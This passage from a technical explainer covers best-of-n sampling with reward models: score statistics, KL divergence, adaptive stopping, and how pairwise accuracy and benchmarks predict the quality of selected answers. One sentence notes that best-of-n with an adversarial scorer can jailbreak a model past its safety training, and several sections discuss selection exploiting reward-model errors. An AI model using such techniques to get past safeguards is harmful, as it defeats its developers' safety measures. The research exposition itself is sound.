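| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.12 | 3.24 |

Going from 4 answers to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.73, but takes 900 more answers instead of 12.

Draw number n + 1 beats all its predecessors with probability 1/(n + 1), so each extra draw is less likely to improve the best score. Doubling the pool compensates for this, because the best answer comes from the new half exactly half the time, whatever n is. If scores are normally distributed, however, each doubling raises the best score by less, because high scores thin out faster the higher one goes. Doubling from 2 to 4 answers adds 0.47 standard deviations on average, from 16 to 32 adds 0.30, and from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.2.

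Other distributions behave differently. The next table gives the average top score for four distributions, in standard deviations above each one's mean. The uniform distribution has a maximum, the exponential has a longer upper tail than the normal, and the Pareto (with tail exponent 3) has a heavy tail, in which extreme values are fairly common.

| n | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
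| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 |

With a uniform distribution, each doubling of n halves the remaining distance to the maximum, and almost nothing is left to gain after 100 draws. With an exponential distribution, each doubling adds about the same amount. With the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, later doublings add more than earlier ones.

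All four columns can describe the same selected answers, because stretching the upper tail of the scores does not change how the answers rank. A steeply rising top score therefore does not show that the answers are improving quickly. It may only reflect the scale of the reward model's scores.

### A perfect selector

In mathematics and programming, a checker can sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones without error. If the base policy solves a problem with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so a perfect selector succeeds with probability

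1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50 = 0.077, so the success rate is 92.3%, up from 5% for a single attempt. On average, about 2.5 of the 50 answers are right, and the selector has to pick only one of them. Doubling n to 100 raises the success rate to 99.4%.

A checker that only marks answers right or wrong produces many ties, so the KL formula overstates the divergence here too. It gives 2.93 nats for n = 50, while the true value is 2.50. The divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, the value for a policy that is always right.

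Reaching a 90% success rate takes about 2.3/p attempts when p is small, or roughly 2,300 attempts when p is 0.001. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, the average success rate rises more slowly with n than it would if every problem had the same p. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the problems and 0.01 for the other half. The average p is 0.255, and a single problem with that p would have a 95% success rate at n = 10. The benchmark reaches only 55%, because about 90% of the hard problems remain unsolved. At n = 100 it reaches 82%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) drew wide attention to this kind of repeated sampling.

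Sampling more attempts never lowers accuracy if the selector is perfect, but it can if the selector is imperfect. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% when a learned reward model chose the answers, and had fallen to 71.5% by n = 512.

### Near-optimal, for the score

A low KL divergence from the base policy is desirable because it preserves most of that policy's abilities, including those the reward model doesn't measure. Another way of reweighting the answers might reach a higher score than best-of-n for the same divergence.

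The best possible reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/β), where a smaller β means stronger selection. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at this policy. Best-of-n instead multiplies by n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of answers with lower scores. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that, for a fixed prompt and without ties, the two reweightings match for only one family of score distributions. In that family, scores have a maximum, and u shrinks exponentially as the score falls below it.

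For other distributions best-of-n loses something, but one can calculate how much. If the aim is a high win rate, the quantile itself serves as the score. If the aim is a high average score and the scores are normal, the best policy shifts the whole distribution upwards by √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Without ties, this gives:

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate, best-of-n | Highest possible win rate | Score gain, best-of-n | Highest possible score gain |
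|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of the optimum at every n, and the difference is negligible beyond a handful of draws. *BoNBoN Alignment* (Gui et al., 2024) showed that the gap is small when every individual answer is very improbable. In the last three rows, best-of-n gets 91% to 94% of the possible gain in the average of normal scores.

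Best-of-n and the optimal policy can still produce quite different outputs. *Sample, Don't Search* shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates exponential reweighting, with a β that shrinks as n grows. But if the base policy's scores are normally distributed, the optimal policy's scores have the same spread as the base policy's, while the scores of outputs selected by best-of-1,000 have only about a third of that spread.

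*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves more generally that best-of-n and the optimal policy become equivalent as answers get longer. The proof treats an answer as a string of independent tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own share of the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to strings in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In both versions, n grows exponentially with length, so at 0.05 nats per token, a 500-token answer would need about 70 billion samples. The divergence per token shrinks to zero, but the total difference between the two policies could still be large.

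The 2024 paper's simulations, which used random base policies and scores, are more relevant to practical sizes. With more than 1,000 possible answers, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimal policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats.

These derivations involve only the proxy reward, not the gold reward, and best-of-n maximises a bad score as efficiently as a good one. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with an adversarial scorer is therefore an effective way to jailbreak a model, that is, to get past its safety training.

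### Measuring every n from one pool

To see what selection does to quality, researchers need to compare several values of n, and running best-of-64 many times over would be expensive. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a way to get every value from a single pool. Draw M answers and sort them from lowest to highest proxy reward. For any n up to M, consider all possible subsets of n answers. The answer at rank i is the best of its subset whenever the other n − 1 members rank below it, which happens in this share of cases:

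C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's measured quality by this share gives an unbiased estimate of the average quality that best-of-n selects.

The five summaries from the opening section can serve as a pool. In order of proxy reward they are D, C, A, B and E, with gold rewards of 3, 5, 8, 7 and 2. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the estimated gold reward is 0.5 + 1.6 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 5.0. Repeating this for each n gives:

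| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 2.0 |

The estimate becomes noisy as n approaches M. At n = 5 it depends entirely on answer E, and another pool of five might not contain such an answer. Researchers therefore need a pool much larger than any n they care about, or many prompts to average over.

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and citing references. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to an unselected one 68% of the time. The best-of-64 answer would have the higher proxy reward 64 times out of 65, or 98.5% of the time.

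This difference does not by itself show that the reward model was poor. A higher score counts as a full win however small the margin, whereas people choose almost at random between answers of similar quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points. A second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted the human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected it to become too optimistic at larger n, because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two models share.

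Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well. In 58% of comparisons, people preferred its answers to those of the starting model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned only on human demonstrations. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. The researchers suggest that best-of-n may have done better because many attempts let the system visit more websites and judge afterwards what it found. They add that the reward model had learned mostly from answers like those best-of-n produces, which may have made it more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning. The best-of-64 answers beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

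The computing budget for extra samples could also go to a larger model. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate amount of selection was generally worthwhile. The efficient choices were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for one with 13 billion, and best-of-64 for one with 175 billion. Doubling the number of parameters raised the score by roughly 0.09 points. The 0.75-point lead of best-of-64 took six doublings of n, which added about 0.13 points each on average, though the first doublings presumably added more than the last.

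### Deciding when to stop drawing

Best-of-n with a fixed n draws as many answers for a prompt whose second answer is excellent as for one whose first 50 are mediocre. An alternative is to draw until an answer reaches a set threshold. If a share w of the base policy's answers qualifies, this takes 1/w draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate is 1 − w/2. The threshold method needs fewer draws than best-of-n to reach the same win rate, but its KL divergence is higher. For example, matching the win rate of best-of-40 requires w = 2/41, which takes 20.5 draws on average instead of 40 and increases the KL divergence by about 0.3 nats.

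Choosing the threshold is a version of Martin Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, a classic in economics, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best one. If all the boxes are alike, the optimal threshold is the prize at which the expected gain from opening one more box equals the cost of opening it. If we measure prizes by quantile, one more draw improves on a best answer at quantile τ by (1 − τ)²/2 on average. If each draw has a cost c of 0.0002 on the same scale, the threshold is the 98th percentile, and reaching it takes 50 draws on average.

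Nobody knows in advance what score marks the 98th percentile for a new prompt, and no fixed score works for every prompt because Bradley-Terry training leaves each with its own arbitrary offset. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate the upper tail while drawing answers. After a minimum number of answers, their method takes the exponential of each score and fits an exponential distribution to the values above the median. This implies a thin upper tail, in which the top raw score rises even more slowly than under a normal distribution. The method uses the fit to estimate the 99th percentile, which becomes the benchmark. It then converts each score into an acceptance rate, which is twice the Bradley-Terry probability of beating the benchmark, capped at 1. An answer one point below the benchmark gets 0.54. Drawing stops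 when the best answer so far exceeds a deliberately high estimate of the optimal threshold.

The experiments used 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, with 960 stored answers for each combination. In a variant where the user sets a target acceptance rate, the method reached targets of 0.75 and above with 15% to 35% fewer answers than a fixed n needed. The reduction was largest for the highest targets. When both methods used the same number of answers on average, the adaptive one found the higher score in more than 54% of comparisons for most of the cost settings.

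Drawing one answer at a time is slow, however, while a server can generate the whole pool for best-of-n in parallel. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* compromises with at most two batches. After the first batch, the method estimates the quantile u of the best answer and computes the expected improvement from N more draws:

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

Twenty more draws should raise the best answer's quantile by 0.058 if it is currently at the 90th percentile, but by only 0.0009 if it is at the 99th. The method draws a second batch, of whatever size looks best, only if the expected improvement outweighs the extra computing and waiting time. It predicts the waiting time from how long the first batch took, so it stops sooner when the server is busy.

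In simulation, the savings were modest when measured only by the number of answers. The method matched the average quantile of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers. With exact knowledge of the quantiles, it would have used 25.0% fewer, so errors in estimating u eliminated more than half of the possible saving. A threshold rule that draws one answer at a time, also with exact knowledge of the quantiles, would use 48.75% fewer.

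The simulations also measured a combined total of answers drawn and waiting time, with one second of waiting counted as 100 answers. If a batch's waiting time grew in proportion to its size, the method cut this total by 28.2%, while a version that ignored the measured time cut it by 9.9%. If waiting time didn't depend on batch size, neither version reduced the total, because drawing all the answers at once was already the best plan. These simulations assumed that the first batch's speed perfectly predicts the second's, which may not be true on a real server.

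Other methods also save computation. Speculative Rejection scores unfinished answers and abandons the weak ones before the base policy completes them. AdaBoN spreads a fixed budget over many prompts and gives more draws to those whose first answers suggest more to gain from further sampling. These methods all try to reach a high proxy reward with less computation, which is a different goal from stopping early because a higher-scoring answer might be worse.

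## What held-out accuracy says about the answers selected

A high proxy reward is useful only if it tracks the gold reward. Developers usually check this with pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labelled pairs held out of training in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%.

### Why a perfect reward model would not score 100%

Some labels are wrong, and even a reward model that matched the gold reward exactly would disagree with them. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model, so they sometimes chose the worse answer. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% contradicted the gold reward's ranking, which means a perfect reward model would score 66.4% on labels like these.

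Disagreement between people gives a rough upper limit on held-out accuracy, even though nobody knows the true order behind their labels. In the summarisation study from the opening section, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. If each researcher departs from a true order independently and at the same rate, that rate is about 16%, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A reward model that always followed the true order would then match about 84% of one researcher's labels. If the researchers' mistakes cluster on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model implies, the limit is lower than 84%.

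An accuracy of 65% is therefore nearly perfect on the simulated labels above, but mediocre on mathematics problems where a checker has verified every answer. A reward model that ranks 85% of pairs in their true order would agree with only about 61% of the labels (0.85 × 0.664 + 0.15 × 0.336) if a third of them were wrong at random, as in the simulation. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because labellers and reward models both tend to make mistakes on close pairs.

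The calculations that follow use accuracy against the true order. Anyone who applies them to noisy labels has to correct for the ceiling first.

### From accuracy to gold reward

The simplest way to connect accuracy with selection is to assume that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed across the base policy's answers to a prompt. The correlation ρ between the proxy and gold rewards is then 1 if there is no noise, and 0.71 if the noise has the same variance as the gold reward.

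Take two random answers. The reward model ranks them correctly if the difference in proxy reward has the same sign as the difference in gold reward. These two differences are also normal, with the same correlation ρ, and the probability that their signs match is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. When both differences are scaled to unit variance, the proxy difference is ρ times the gold difference plus √(1 − ρ²) times an independent standard normal variable. If the gold difference and the independent variable are the coordinates of a point, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates positive from negative gold differences, and another separates positive from negative proxy differences. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ), and the ranking is wrong exactly when the point falls in one of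 the two wedges between them. The wedges cover a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, which is therefore the probability of a wrong ranking.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same noise model but writes the accuracy as an integral, which it describes as too complex to solve analytically and computes numerically. The closed form above, a standard result for the signs of two correlated normal variables, solves that integral.

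The gain from selection follows in one more step. Among answers whose proxy reward lies z standard deviations above average, the gold reward lies ρz standard deviations above average. Best-of-n therefore raises the gold reward by ρ times the expected maximum of n normal draws, which was 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. In standard deviations of gold reward, the gains are:

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
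|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Choosing the best of 16 answers with an 85% accurate reward model yields a larger gain (1.57) than choosing the best of 1,000 with a 65% accurate one (1.47). Matching the larger gain with the weaker model would take more than 2,000 answers. Under these assumptions, a developer with a weak reward model should generally improve it before sampling more answers.

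Increasing accuracy also has diminishing returns. An increase from 55% to 65% raises ρ by 0.30, but an increase from 85% to 95% raises it by only 0.10.

On the gold reward's scale, the proxy reward of the selected answer rises by the expected maximum divided by ρ, but only a share ρ² of that rise is real improvement. That share is 21% at 65% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 79% at 85%. In this model, extra samples still raise the gold reward at any accuracy above 50%, because the gain is a positive constant times a quantity that keeps growing with n.

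This conclusion depends on the noise being equally large for good and bad answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if the size of the noise varies with the gold reward, best-of-n converges on answers with the gold reward at which the noise is largest as n grows. If that gold reward is below average, best-of-n with a large n does worse than picking an answer at random.

### Equal accuracy, different selections

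Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, wherever the pair falls in the order. In the opening example with four summaries, the reward model's only mistake was to reverse A and B, so best-of-4 missed A, the best summary. A reward model that instead reversed C and D, the two weakest summaries, would have the same 83% accuracy but would return A.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose two hypothetical reward models both rank every answer in the better half of the base policy's output above every answer in the worse half. The "top-sorter" also ranks the better half perfectly but orders the worse half at random, and the "bottom-sorter" does the reverse.

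Half of all random pairs contain one answer from each half, and both reward models get these right. Another quarter of the pairs lie within the better half and the last quarter within the worse half. Each reward model gets one of these quarters entirely right and half of the other, so both have an accuracy of 87.5%. What they select is quite different:

| | Average gold percentile, n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | Chance of picking the best of four |
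|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-sorter | 79 | 94 | 99.9 | 95% |
| Bottom-sorter | 73 | 75 | 75 | 60% |

The two reward models perform similarly with four answers. By n = 16, adding more answers no longer improves the bottom-sorter's selections, because it picks at random from the better half however many answers there are.

Based on the last column, testing whether a reward model can find the best of four answers seems better than measuring pairwise accuracy, because it easily distinguishes the two models and pairwise accuracy doesn't.

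When n is large, an ordinary set of test pairs contains almost no evidence about the reward model's accuracy on the answers that best-of-n selects. Best-of-1,000 nearly always returns an answer with a proxy reward in the top 1%. Only one random pair in 10,000 has both answers in the top 1%, so a test with 3,000 random pairs would probably contain no such pair.

### Ten reward models and 90 comparisons

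Wen and colleagues measured how well accuracy predicts the result of selection. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on the same preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. The researchers ran best-of-n on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, with n = 1,280. They also trained language models against each reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

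For each combination, they divided the gold reward gained by optimising the proxy by the gold reward gained by optimising the gold reward itself. For best-of-n under the normal-noise model, this ratio equals ρ. Accuracy would then determine the ratio, so ranking the proxies by accuracy would also rank them by this ratio.

The link was looser in the experiment, where the rank correlation between accuracy and result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Proxies with similar accuracy produced clearly different results. The researchers also scored the most accurate proxy as one divided by its rank among the nine results, so the best proxy would score 1 and the second-best 0.5. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, which means the most accurate proxy was usually a good choice but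 often not the best.

This test is fairly favourable to accuracy because the ten networks share a starting point and training prompts, and differ mainly in the amount of random label noise. Real reward models differ in many more ways. The 90 combinations are also far from independent, since they come from only ten networks.

Wen and colleagues then compared their best-of-n results with the curve that the normal-noise model predicts, and found outliers. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as selection increased. When it was trained on labels with 15% flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Under the normal-noise model, the gold reward would never fall as selection increased. The model is useful for estimating how much a given accuracy would improve the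 selected answers if the errors fit its assumptions, but measuring accuracy can't show whether they do.

### Better tests from the same labels

Including more answers per prompt can make a test set slightly better at predicting the best-of-n result. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt, or ten pairs, the correlation between accuracy and the best-of-n result was 0.656, compared with 0.635 for one pair per prompt. Most ways of scoring the five-answer ranking did about equally well, and the best, a rank correlation measure called ξ, reached 0.677. These differences are small compared with the variation between random test sets.

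Collecting five answers per prompt takes more work than collecting two, so the researchers also compared test sets with the same total number of answers. Test sets with more answers per prompt and fewer prompts generally predicted results better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The researchers then simulated labellers whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, and held the number of comparisons constant. Extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded when the number of comparisons was small, and they made little difference for PPO.

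Calibration, by contrast, predicted the best-of-n result poorly, with a correlation of only 0.17 between calibration error and that result. A reward model is well calibrated if its score gaps match actual win rates, so that an answer leading by one point wins 73% of the time. The weak correlation fits the fact that best-of-n uses the order of the scores and ignores the gaps.

The correlation also depends on which prompts are used to measure accuracy. Best-of-n results in mathematics correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but at 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. Code results also correlated most strongly with accuracy on code prompts (0.72). However, results on ordinary chat prompts correlated more strongly with accuracy on hard chat prompts (0.68) than with accuracy on ordinary ones (0.53). Rewording the test prompts had little effect on the correlation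 for best-of-n.

The test pairs that best predicted best-of-n results put a middling answer against a poor one, which seems to go against the argument that the top of the ranking matters most. For PPO, pairs that put a good answer against a middling one were better predictors. The researchers suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks good answers. Another possible reason is that good answers are often close in quality. All ten reward models may do badly on such pairs, so the pairs would do little to distinguish between the models.

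### A stronger link on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.87, between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. But for most of the 1,865 prompts in their benchmark, RewardBench 2, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so the benchmark does not measure pairwise accuracy.

Getting all three comparisons right is harder than getting one right, so scores are lower than pairwise accuracies. If the three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 89% would give a score of 70%. In practice they tend to go right or wrong together, because all three involve the same correct answer. A score of 70% could therefore correspond to a pairwise accuracy anywhere from 70% to 89%.

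The prompts cover six areas: factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, precise instruction following and ties. Precise instruction following prompts set a condition the answer has to meet, such as avoiding the letter u. Ties prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not been public before, which makes it less likely that reward models had trained on them. Factuality scores correlated best with the quality of the selected answers overall, and mathematics scores predicted results in both mathematics and coding.

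Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and there the benchmark was a much poorer guide. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model built from | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
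| Tulu 8B | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns average over different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other. Before PPO, the language model scored 54.1. The Llama-based reward model had the highest benchmark score and the best result in best-of-n selection, yet it barely improved the language model in PPO. Among Tulu-based reward models trained on suitable prompts, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 led to nearly the same PPO result. The researchers conclude that the reward model and the language model should come from the same lineage for PPO, though this didn't matter for best-of-n.

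### Why one study finds 0.87 and another 0.75

The 0.87 is a linear correlation and the 0.75 is a rank correlation, but the difference between them also has more substantial reasons.

The correlation between benchmark scores and downstream results depends partly on the range of reward models tested. A reward model trained on flipped labels will predictably select badly, and including a few like it raises any correlation. Across the 17 reward models with published results, the benchmark score has a linear correlation of 0.92 with the best-of-16 result, but this falls to 0.66 without the three weakest. For PPO, excluding those three changes the correlation from 0.72 to −0.72, because the remaining reward models with the highest scores were mostly the Llama-based ones. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they suggest that benchmarks are much more useful for weeding out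 bad reward models than for choosing between good ones.

Wen and colleagues saw something similar in a side experiment with reward models trained on different amounts of the same data. Accuracy predicted these models' results much less well than it did for networks of different sizes, which they suggest is because the models were too similar in accuracy.

The studies also differed in selection pressure, with Malik and colleagues using 16 answers per prompt and Wen and colleagues using 1,280. The top-sorter and the bottom-sorter were six percentiles apart at n = 4 and 25 apart at n = 1,000. When n is large, the result depends on a small part of the ranking that accuracy hardly measures, so the correlation should weaken. Neither study varied n to test this. A correlation of 0.87 at n = 16 is good evidence about best-of-16 but much weaker evidence about best-of-1,000.

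Malik and colleagues tried stronger language models as the source of answers and decided against them. These models gave so many correct answers that the reward model's choice hardly mattered, and results on different tasks stopped correlating with each other. The 0.87 therefore comes from a base policy weak enough for selection to matter. The benchmark may predict less when the answers come from a much stronger model.

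Most of their tasks also have right or wrong answers, and judging taste is harder. *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's known wishes and one that deliberately ignored them. The best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its best category. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model, which leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking, got 67% to 72%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on this kind of data got only 58% to 61%. In this paper, benchmark and best-of-n results had a rank correlation of only 0.26.

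In the standard set-up, the reward models received the question and the two answers but no information about the user. They could still beat chance because most people share some of the individual users' wishes. Differences in general quality may also have helped. The paper describes the two answers as equally good apart from the user's wishes, but its human raters gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for helpfulness, for example 4.30 against 4.97 out of 5 on questions about society and culture.

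### Whose answers should the test contain?

Test pairs can be too easy for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a test for mathematics. They had 14 public reward models select among up to 1,024 answers per problem, and tracked both the proxy reward and the share of correct answers as n grew. They measured over-optimisation as the area between the two curves relative to the area under the curve for correct answers. This is broader than the earlier definition, since the gap between the curves can widen without any fall in correctness. The measure predicted best-of-64 results well, but required more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they looked for a test that could predict it with less computation.

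Four of the 16 designs show what made the difference. The last column gives r², the share of the variation in over-optimisation that the test score accounts for, with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the base policy:

| Correct answer | Wrong answers | Scoring | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 version without preference training | Pairwise | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | Pairwise | 0.82 |
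| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | Average of nine pairs | 0.85 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | Correct answer must beat all nine | 0.94 |

The original RewardBench used the design in the top row for mathematics, and it predicted almost nothing. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics.

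The last two rows use the same answers but score them differently. Averaging over the nine pairs gives ordinary pairwise accuracy. Requiring the correct answer to beat all nine is much closer to what best-of-n does, and it predicted better. The gap was wider with Llama 3 8B as the base policy, where r² was 0.64 for the average and 0.80 for the stricter score. This is the same difference as between the top-sorter and the bottom-sorter, but in real reward models. The r² values may be somewhat inflated, since the tests and the measurements used the same 500 problems.

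In a smaller trial with nine reward models and n = 16, tests with three correct and three wrong answers from various models predicted best-of-n results in coding better than two existing benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The link was less certain in safety, but both benchmarks still predicted results worse than the tests did, and RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results.

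Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a test too closely to their measure of over-optimisation. Test designs that predicted over-optimisation almost perfectly were worse at predicting PPO results than some designs that predicted over-optimisation less well.

Who wrote the answers matters too, because a reward model can be accurate on one language model's answers and poor on another's. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models with different mixtures of pairs. Some pairs came from the base policy, a small model called Pythia-2.8B, and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from other models. A larger reward model supplied the labels. The two extremes were:

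| Source of training pairs | Accuracy on base policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy only | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| UltraFeedback only | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback is far more accurate than the other on UltraFeedback pairs, but less accurate on the base policy's answers, which are what best-of-n selects among. Its accuracy on those answers is 58.7%, compared with 66.0% for the other reward model. Under the normal-noise model, these accuracies correspond to ρ = 0.27 and ρ = 0.48, so selecting with the other reward model would gain almost 80% more gold reward, whatever n is.

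Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the base policy's own answers. Their ten reward models had all trained on pairs from the same sources, so none had an advantage on any particular model's answers. Testing on the base policy's answers probably matters most when the reward models have trained on different kinds of answers, as they usually have when a developer chooses among public ones.

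Reward models also tend to favour answers from the language model they were built from. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found a slight but statistically significant preference. If many of a benchmark's answers come from one family of models, reward models built from that family could score higher on it if those answers are mostly correct, or lower if they are mostly wrong. RewardBench 2 includes answers from 20 models partly for this reason.

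### What reinforcement learning needs besides accuracy

Accuracy predicts PPO results less well than best-of-n results in both studies. Razin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the spread of the reward model's scores.

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score is above the current average, and the further above it is, the larger the change. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the changes are tiny and training progresses very slowly. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower limit tenfold.

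To test this, they squeezed the gold reward's scores together without changing their order, which produced a reward model with 100% accuracy and very little variance. Training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with reward models whose accuracies were around 60% to 75%. Score variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one epoch. Accuracy correlated negatively, at −0.28 on the base policy's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. These negative correlations don't show that accuracy does harm, because there were only a handful of reward models and the squeezed one pulls the figures down. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could start to fall.

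Squeezing a reward model's scores closer together does not affect best-of-n, because their order stays the same. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, so a reward model can be excellent for selection even when it is nearly useless for training.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which ranking errors matter in reinforcement learning. Answers that score below the current average generally don't become more likely, so ranking them wrongly among themselves makes little difference. The paper defines a "harm-aware accuracy" that ignores a ranking error when all the rejected answers score below the language model's average. Suppose the average is 2, the preferred answer scores 1.0 and the rejected one scores 1.5. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If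 the rejected answer scored 3, it would be an error under both.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But it was still a poor predictor, as its rank correlation with the rise stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

Some reward-model errors can speed up reinforcement learning. If the language model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score avoids this. Best-of-n can't benefit this way. If the excellent answer is in the pool, a perfect ranking already selects it, and if it isn't, underrating the mediocre answer can only lead to a worse choice.

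Shang and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning, but forgiving harmless errors also makes sense for best-of-n, with a much higher cut-off. At n = 16, best-of-n selects an answer from the lower 80% of proxy rewards only if all 16 answers fall in that range, which happens in fewer than 3% of pools. Ranking errors among those answers therefore hardly matter, yet pairs drawn entirely from that range make up 64% of all random pairs.

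## How true quality rises and then falls under selection

Held-out accuracy provides little information about the few answers that best-of-n picks when n is large. A more direct test is to increase selection pressure and measure the gold reward as it rises. Gao and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022, and later studies of over-optimisation still use its design.

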